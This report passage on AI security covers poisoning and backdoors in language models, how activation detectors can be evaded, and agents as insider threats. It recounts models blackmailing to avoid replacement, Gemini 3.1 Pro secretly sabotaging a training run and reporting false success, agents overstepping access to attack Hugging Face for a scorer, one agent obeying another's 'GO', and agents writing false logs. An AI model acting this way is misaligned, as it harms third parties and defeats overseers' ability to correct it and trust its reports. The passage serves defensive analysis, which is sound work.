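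*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite for an attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject more often. The share of poisoned examples mattered, since 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. One possible reason is that clean examples work directly against a general change in what a model talks about, but not against a response to a rare trigger that they don't contain.

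### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues' largest model was small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text-continuing model into an assistant.

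Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. In the more successful version, the trigger was a file path containing the target company's name, so an employee's ordinary request could set it off.

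The largest agent issued the harmful command in 50.9% of single attempts. When the researchers gave it 32 attempts at each request, it did so at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures are averages of three training runs. The middle model's result ranged from 24% to 84% across those runs, which makes the trend with size less certain.

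Standard tests did not reveal the backdoors. On general benchmarks, the poisoned version of the largest model averaged 58.5% and the clean version averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The poison in this experiment totalled about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried cutting it to 2,500 short documents, with a rare string as the trigger. The agent then issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, down from 20% with the full amount. That result comes from a single run. A few thousand documents may be enough to cause occasional harmful behaviour, but there is no evidence yet that they can cause it reliably.

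Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their tests, but they could not afford to check. They also did not test a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that adds a different security flaw to each program the agent edits.

### Fine-tuning a model to write until the limit

Poisoning can also lengthen a model's answers, so it is another way to carry out the attacks on cost and capacity described earlier. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on ten examples, one of them poisoned, for less than a dollar. When they asked the model to repeat something, it wrote until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, while a version trained on ten clean examples averaged 489 tokens. The scores for ordinary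 questions did not change.

One poisoned example in ten is 10% of the data, and the model was trained on it five times. A supplier who added one poisoned example to 100,000 others would probably have much less effect. The long answers appeared only when someone asked for repetition, so this was more a weakness that any user could find than a hidden backdoor.

Gao and colleagues had more success acting as model publishers, who control the training as well as the data. They trained four open models to write long answers when a trigger phrase appeared. On one set of test questions, poisoned data alone raised the average answer length from under 160 tokens to between about 3,000 and 9,600. Also changing the training objective to make the stop token less likely raised it to between 13,700 and 16,384. Control over training, which a contractor or engineer would have, therefore made the attack considerably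 stronger.

Later studies extended the idea to newer models but did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment. *BadThink* (2025) and *BadReasoner* (2025) planted triggers that make reasoning models think at excessive length while still answering correctly. In *BadReasoner*, the attacker could also control how long the model reasoned.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, poisoned 2% of the requests for brief summaries in the fine-tuning data of four open models. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, but summaries of news articles only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The extra text was accurate, so users would have little reason to complain except about the higher bill. In another version, the trigger was the ordinary word "briefly", and its synonyms had a similar effect, so honest customers who wanted short answers would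 set off the backdoor themselves.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

In all these experiments, someone who knew the trigger could easily find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from every possible test. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

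A backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance, when each is equally likely. The definition has a black-box version, in which the algorithm can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and a white-box version, in which it also has access to the weights and the training data.

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography already depends on their existence. The firm adds a component to the model that checks for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify. If one part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the component overrides the classifier's decision.

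An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to see this happen. If a forgery takes 2¹²⁸ guesses, a computer that makes a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years. But this construction does not hide the component, so an auditor who looks inside the model might notice it.

The white-box theorem is much more surprising, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values while only the output layer learns. One kind computes

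sign of Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets the *w*ᵢ. The firm follows the training procedure exactly, except that it chooses the *g*ᵢ so that, for its secret key *k*, every product *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus a half.

Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, and so does the decision. The doctored *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. For the other kind of network, which uses ReLU, the proof assumes that finding a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables is infeasible.

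The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiment, for instance, came from poisoned data, and the theorem doesn't show that those are undetectable. Language models also have many layers, and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof compares a suspect model's weights with a known random distribution, and that nobody knows such a distribution for the weights of a finished pre-trained model.

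Researchers have since tried to extend the theory to more models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with many layers and uses a stricter definition of undetectability that puts no limit on the auditor's computing power. The theorem's current limits may therefore not last.

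### Why a data supplier can't use the same trick

The firm in the theorem either adds a component to the model or chooses its random numbers, and a data supplier can do neither. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits how well the supplier can hide a backdoor.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and can teach it to the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

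The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An operator could collect these after an attack but wouldn't have them beforehand. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule once the defender has those examples, and doesn't guarantee a way to detect that a model has a backdoor.

### Looking at activations

An auditor with the weights can look for signs of a backdoor in the model's activations. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in some backdoored models, parts of the attention step focus on the trigger and override the rest of the text.

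*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detector that compares a suspect model's activations with those of another model and ranks groups of prompts by how much the activations differ. In all eight backdoored models, the group containing the trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But the detector could rank that group only because the tested prompts included it. One trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, which an auditor might cover by testing many subjects, but an auditor is unlikely to guess a trigger that is a random string.

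Li and colleagues instead search for the trigger by looking for words that make a model's answers unusually long. They report that this search recovers the true trigger without access to the training data. The method works because they already know what kind of behaviour to look for.

Backdoors planted during pretraining may leave fewer signs. Two studies examined Gaperon-8B, which its developers trained to switch from English to French when given nine tokens of Latin. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that if such a backdoor runs through the model's normal machinery, detectors that look for unusual activations could miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that tools for identifying the language from the activations still indicated English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to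 write French.

Someone who controls training can also train the model to evade such a test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that adding a penalty for visible differences between triggered and normal activations can defeat detectors of this type. A contractor or engineer who runs training could add this penalty, but a data supplier couldn't, because they can't change the training objective.

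### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, fine-tuned models to output a fixed string of up to 100 random characters when triggered. Later fine-tuning on harmless data disabled the backdoor in Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights.

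Hu and colleagues got the opposite result. Their largest agent's success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after three successive stages of clean training. The two experiments used different models and behaviours and introduced the backdoor at different stages, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. Souly and colleagues got an intermediate result, in which a backdoor that switched a model from English to German faded slowly as they continued training on clean text.

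A contractor could try to make the backdoor survive further training by the customer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer would notice that training had no effect, so a careful attacker would probably settle for a network that only partly resists training.

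Even when retraining removes a backdoor, the defender can't easily confirm it, because checking that the backdoor is gone requires knowing the trigger.

### Knowing where the data came from

Filtering forces an attacker to submit more poisoned documents, but it is hard to filter enough of them when the attack needs only a fixed number, in the low hundreds, to get through. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter catches 99% of poisoned ones, the attacker needs to submit 25,000. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which suggests that an attacker could place that many documents on the open web.

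The filter must also be able to detect poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, and *Phantom Transfer* describes poisoned examples that survive data screening.

Records of who supplied each document help even when its content looks harmless, because a developer can favour sources it trusts and limit how much it accepts from others. Suppose a company hires people to write fine-tuning examples and accepts no more than 200 from each. A backdoor that needs 750 examples would then take at least four of them working together. The limit gives much less protection on the open web, where one person can run many accounts. It also wouldn't help with a tiny data set like Gao and colleagues', where one example was enough.

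If an operator discovers a backdoor, they can use the records to find other documents from the same source. Removing those documents from the collection doesn't remove their effect from the model, though, and retraining a large model is expensive.

### Training logs and random numbers

To guard against a contractor or an engineer, the records have to cover the training as well as the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a hired firm could provide a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The customer also has to specify the procedure, so the proof doesn't help a bank that hired the firm for its expertise.

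The firm could still produce such a proof for a model with the white-box backdoor, because it followed the procedure and tampered only with the random numbers. Similarly, if the log of a repeatable run contains random numbers that the attacker chose, repeating the run reproduces the backdoor exactly. The customer should therefore supply the random seed and require the firm to use a standard public generator. An auditor can then recompute the numbers and compare them with the log.

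### Which position each defence constrains

Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions and checking its commands before they run. If a model has been trained with Gao and colleagues' method to keep writing, a cap on output length limits the damage. None of these measures would help a user who gets gibberish instead of the answer they need.

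| Defence | Data supplier | Fine-tuning contractor | Engineer who controls training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records and limits | Strong if the developer knows its suppliers, weaker on the open web | Useful only if the customer controls the data | Weak if the engineer can edit the data or records |
| Examining activations | Useful if the auditor can guess the kind of trigger or behaviour | Weaker, because the contractor can train the model to evade it | Weaker still if the engineer runs the test |
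| Retraining on clean data | Works in some experiments | Less reliable, because the contractor can prepare for it | Little use if the engineer does the retraining |
| Verified training and independent random numbers | None, because the training is honest | Strong if the customer specifies the procedure | Strong if other people keep and check the records |
| Limits on commands and output | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm if someone else sets the limits |

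The engineer is the hardest to constrain because almost every defence depends on someone other than the engineer to operate it. A large company could have separate teams assemble the data, supply the random seed and test the finished model, but at a start-up with ten employees, the engineer may do all three.

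## AI agents that hold an employee's access

The only engineer at a start-up may hand part of the work to an AI agent. To prepare the data, start the training run and report on it, the agent needs the engineer's access to the code, the computers and perhaps the company's email. This access makes the agent an insider, as CISA defines the term for people.

The three kinds of human insider threat also apply to agents. An agent can act against its operator, for example by secretly undoing a manager's decision. It can be careless and delete the only backup to free up disk space. An attacker can also take it over through prompt injection and use the employee's access without stealing a password. A hostile tool can make an agent overspend in much the same way.

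*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose training has given it a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The human equivalent is a loyal employee who misunderstands what the company wants but passes every security check. The survey's definition requires the agent to behave correctly when tested, so its claim that no test before deployment can detect such an agent follows from the definition. Much of the evidence about real agents, however, comes from agents that misbehaved during tests.

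### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Anthropic gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could realistically only accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

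Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios let the models cause different harms, such as helping with corporate espionage. In the most extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Most of the models were willing to do this when they were threatened with replacement and also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's.

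Critics can object that the researchers built the scenarios to produce this behaviour. The researchers agreed that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". But they argued that the similar behaviour of models from different developers points to a general risk rather than one company's mistake. They added that companies do give agents specific objectives and access to large amounts of information.

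That is a good reason to test for the problem, but an operator can't predict from it how often blackmail will occur. The experiments measured a 96% rate of blackmail once an agent was in such a situation, but not how often such situations arise. If they arise once in ten million sessions, 100 million sessions would produce about ten cases of blackmail at that rate. If they arise once in ten billion, the same 100 million sessions would probably produce none.

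### What later models did

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, and that later safety training did not remove it because that training was almost entirely chat without tools.

Training a model on good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test reduced its rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Since those examples look nothing like the test, the model probably learned more than how to pass it.

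A model may still behave well because it recognises the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of a similar set of scenarios. The model often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Haiku 4.5 is also the first model in the run of perfect scores, so its score may not show how it would behave outside a test.

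Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent works on a fictional research project that is about to run training meant to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The project leader has overruled the agent's objection. In the run the paper describes in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training ran normally but removed nothing. It reported that the training had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the leader asked whether the training had used the approved file.

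Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so secretly in 200 runs. But most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the training without permission and said so, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. An operator can undo a change that the agent reports, but the agent has still overruled the person in charge.

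Twenty runs per model can miss a rare behaviour. A model that sabotages 10% of the time has a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may be unusually good at eliciting sabotage from Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

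### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies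 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders to OpenAI because they started from access that OpenAI had given them.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 were at most 3.5% of the total. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined. An agent's chance of taking part therefore seems to have depended mostly on whether it had found the board. Agents that found it were usually stuck on a task with no solution.

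The agents also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure.

METR took no payment for its work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it deceived them deliberately.

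### An accidental outage and an order from another agent

Agents also caused careless damage in the weeks around the attack. In earlier runs, they had used OpenAI's internal service for software packages so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of activity. The agents were already misusing the service, but the outage itself looks like a side effect. It was a denial of service from inside, and it disrupted a service the agents themselves needed.

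The attack on Hugging Face included an incident similar to a hijacking. According to OpenAI, one agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused after writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

This resembles prompt injection, except that the order came from another of OpenAI's agents working toward the same goal, rather than from an outside attacker. An attacker who could post on the board might have had the same effect with those two letters.

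### What the agents were trying to do

METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. In its classification, 97 agents mentioned getting access to or information about the scorer, the program that marks ExploitGym tasks, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The main reason for joining was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

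OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it "a primary driver" of the incident. In both accounts, many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores.

Whether this counts as malice is disputed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents often joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task, and some after questioning whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part.

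If the agents' written reasoning reflects why they acted, joining the attack anyway seems closer to negligence, in CISA's sense, than to malice. That reasoning is uncertain evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not determine its behaviour. But an employee who broke into another company to meet a work target would not escape prosecution by saying they intended no damage.

### How the companies discovered it

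Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system that sorts security alerts with language models flagged the attack, and that the company then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were involved.

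The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a separate alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's security team to an ExploitGym run. A day later the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and this overlap linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

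OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

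After the 4 July outage, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not realise that a message board existed or what it meant. Like Google in Ding's case, OpenAI had evidence that it did not connect in time.

### Where the comparison with employees holds

These agents benefited from trust, much as a dishonest employee does. The on-call staff in June knew that the strange activity came from a legitimate evaluation. They would probably have responded more harshly to the same traffic from an unknown address.

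Logs are as useful against agents as they were against Ding, and an agent's logs can also include its written reasoning, which no employer has for its staff. OpenAI was not running its current system for monitoring this reasoning on these evaluations, but estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI has improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

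A log is less reliable if an insider can alter it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples it found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The operator should therefore keep an agent's log where the agent can't write to it.

### Where it fails

Employees differ, so someone who wants help with a crime risks asking a colleague who will report it. The agents were mostly copies of one model, and few objected. Such similarity weakens the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. Two reviewers who err independently would both approve 0.05² = 0.25% of them. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and reads the same request, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share that both approve could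 stay near 5%.

The agents on the message board had their own system of approvals and vetoes, which worked only some of the time. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. But an operator can withdraw every copy of a model at once, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. No employer could do the same with 700 staff without closing most of its business.

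Agents are also fast. Over five days, 70,000 messages and files amount to an average of about one every six seconds. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the July rate, the agents would have exchanged about 290 more messages and files in that time.

Ding's prison sentence may deter an engineer who is tempted to copy files. Courts can't punish an agent, and the threat of shutdown seems a poor substitute. In Anthropic's experiment, the prospect of replacement prompted the blackmail. At OpenAI, METR found agents that risked ending their own runs to gather information for the other agents. Legal penalties can still give the company that operates the agents a reason to supervise them.

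### Narrow permissions that expire

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new, but it recommends established remedies: least privilege, credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring of the accounts that machines use.

An agent that prepares expense claims needs to read receipts and draft forms. It doesn't need the employee's access to payment approvals or the payroll file. Without that access, the agent can't send out the payroll file, even if it tries to follow an instruction to do so that someone has hidden in a receipt.

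Narrow permissions are harder to design when many agents share a service. The agents in July could use the message board with only the permissions they needed to install software, so each agent's access would have looked modest in a review. The operator also has to consider what a thousand agents could do together with the same permission.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful. If a credential leaks at a random moment, one that lasts 90 days gives the thief 45 days on average, while one that lasts an hour gives 30 minutes. At one action per second, 30 minutes still allows 1,800 actions, so expiry can't replace narrow permissions. An agent that works overnight needs its credential renewed, and if renewal is automatic, a hijacked agent gets new credentials too.

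### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent logs in under an employee's name, the log can't show whether the agent or the employee deleted a file, and the employee may get the blame. If many agents share one login, the operator can't block one without blocking them all. OpenAI had given many research agents a shared credential for the package service, and after the outage it removed that credential from new work.

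The agents had the same problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one of them accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

A company should therefore give each agent its own account, linked to the person responsible for the agent. This means more accounts to manage, and forgotten ones are also a risk. The company can reduce that risk by closing each account automatically when the agent's task ends.

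### Human approval of irreversible actions

A person can't approve everything agents do. If ten agents each take 300 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all takes 25 hours a day. If only 1% of the actions need approval, reviewing those takes 15 minutes a day. Long queues also encourage people to click "approve" without reading.

The obvious candidates for human approval are actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending money, deleting the last copy of a file or publishing something. Lynch and colleagues mention a real agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. The post could be deleted later, but only after people had read it. Requiring a person to approve anything the agent publishes would have given its owner a chance to stop the post.

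The system that carries out the action has to enforce the rule, because an agent can mistake another agent's "GO" for permission. The reviewer needs to see the action itself as well as the agent's description of it. In the simulated research project, the leader uncovered the sabotage by asking direct questions, which worked only because Gemini answered truthfully. Checking the file's digital signature before training would have revealed the swap without relying on the agent's honesty.

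Some irreversible actions look harmless when an agent requests them. Reading a customer list changes nothing in the company's files, but if the agent later includes the list in a message to an outsider, the company can't undo the disclosure. Requiring approval for every read would make the agent useless. The operator can instead let the agent read the list without approval and require approval for any message it then sends outside the company.

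## How a defender should redo the threat model

The AI service failures the public knows most about came from floods of traffic, heavy demand and technical faults. A defender who plans only for sponge examples and hidden backdoors could therefore spend the first month on the wrong problem. It makes more sense to start with past outages, then work out how far they can guide a company's plans.

### What has taken services offline

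On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept failing. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time and records a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. At 7:49 p.m. the company attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident the next afternoon.

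Attack traffic can be hard to tell from a surge in real users. According to The Stack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested in the week of the November attack that the outages came from unexpectedly high demand. When ChatGPT first launched, OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake and taken real users for a DDoS attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the November attack. OpenAI's log gives no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the traffic consisted of junk packets or prompts.

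More is known about the attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025, mostly from outside observers. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* says that on 27 January the company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, though existing users could still log in. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reports that NSFocus, which sells protection against such attacks, saw three waves against DeepSeek's API and two against its chat site between 20 and 27 January.

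These attacks on DeepSeek were mainly reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests to public servers, such as time servers, and forges the return address so that the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. When DeepSeek moved to a new address on 28 January, the attackers followed. The security laboratory XLab later saw two networks of hijacked devices join in, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*.

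The same attacks would have worked against an online shop. They may not explain the whole disruption, which lasted several days. The waves against the API averaged 35 minutes, and those against the chat site averaged an hour. If each wave was a single attack, the five waves lasted less than four hours in total. Later attacks probably contributed, and so did demand, since DeepSeek's app was more popular than ChatGPT's on Apple's store that week.

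On 3 September 2026, three competing services had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives start times of about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok and shortly before 15:00 for ChatGPT. Users sent more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT to the outage-tracking site Downdetector, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

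Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", OpenAI a routing error, and SpaceX an outage at the Memphis computing centre behind Grok. Nobody has publicly identified an attack or a common cause. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a general outage. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its own problems on the failures of Claude and Grok.

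### How far to trust the record

Data from inside a provider also points to ordinary faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% were infrastructure failures such as faulty machines.

However, Ranganathan and colleagues had no category for attacks. The engine failures they recorded include timeouts, exhausted resources and errors in the key-value cache, and an attack like Fill and Squeeze could cause any of these. An engineer who restarts an overloaded server may never find out why it was overloaded, so some of the 60% could be unrecognised attacks.

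Public reports have a different bias, towards attacks that outsiders can see. NSFocus and XLab could observe the floods without DeepSeek's help, but usually only the operator can see that someone is sending prompts designed to produce long answers. A company that receives an inflated bill may attribute it to normal customer use, and it has little reason to publicise an attack it discovers. If each such attack had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 attacks had become public.

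Researchers who catalogue threats face the same shortage of incidents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning systems, 38 from two incident databases and 55 from academic papers.

The record justifies preparing for floods, overload and supplier failures first. But it is too limited to show that attacks on the model itself are rare, and the experiments show that some of them take very few resources to try.

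### What three classifications leave out

A defender can use published classifications of attacks as checklists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, such as a loss of availability, and by what the attacker can control, such as training data, weights, source code or documents that a model reads.

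For generative models, they describe three ways planted instructions can deny service. The instructions can give the model a slow task to do before it answers, forbid it to use a tool such as web search, or make it replace letters with lookalikes that the next program can't read. The index lists sponge examples and similar attacks, which they call energy-latency attacks, only under predictive AI, the category that includes classifiers. A diagram of attacks on generative AI includes "increased computation", but the index has no matching entry.

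Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' access, which excludes attacks that only increase the operator's bill. They also leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional classifications, so a defender who used only their list would miss the floods that hit DeepSeek.

The scheme has no separate class for insiders, so an employee and a stranger who can edit the same document have the same capability. This helps a defender work out which attacks are possible, but the defences differ because a company can supervise an employee or withdraw their access. A map of an AI model's life cycle in the same work lists "Insider Threats" under the heading "Not Shown".

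MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, to which Shumailov and colleagues helped add sponge examples, deals with costs more directly. Its *Denial of AI Service* entry, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND, covers both floods of requests and inputs that force useless computation. *Cost Harvesting*, also reproduced there, covers attacks that run up the victim's bill through many simple queries, a few demanding ones, or prompts that make an agent waste resources. ATLAS classifies LLMjacking as resource hijacking instead, because the thief wants to use the model, though the victim's bill may be the same.

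Cunningham (2026) describes an expansion of ATLAS that added a filter for each technique's maturity. One unofficial copy, insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, rates attacks that run up the victim's bill as "Feasible", meaning that nobody has demonstrated them publicly. The copy may be old, and published experiments in which hostile tools ran up agents' bills contradict that rating. Another unofficial copy, PromptRiskDB, lists defences against denial of service that include limiting the number of queries and timing out queries that use a lot of compute, but not limiting tokens.

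ATLAS also has no attack stage specific to insiders. A third-party summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (taking data out). Ding already had access to Google's files, so a defender watching for the early stages of a break-in would have had nothing to detect.

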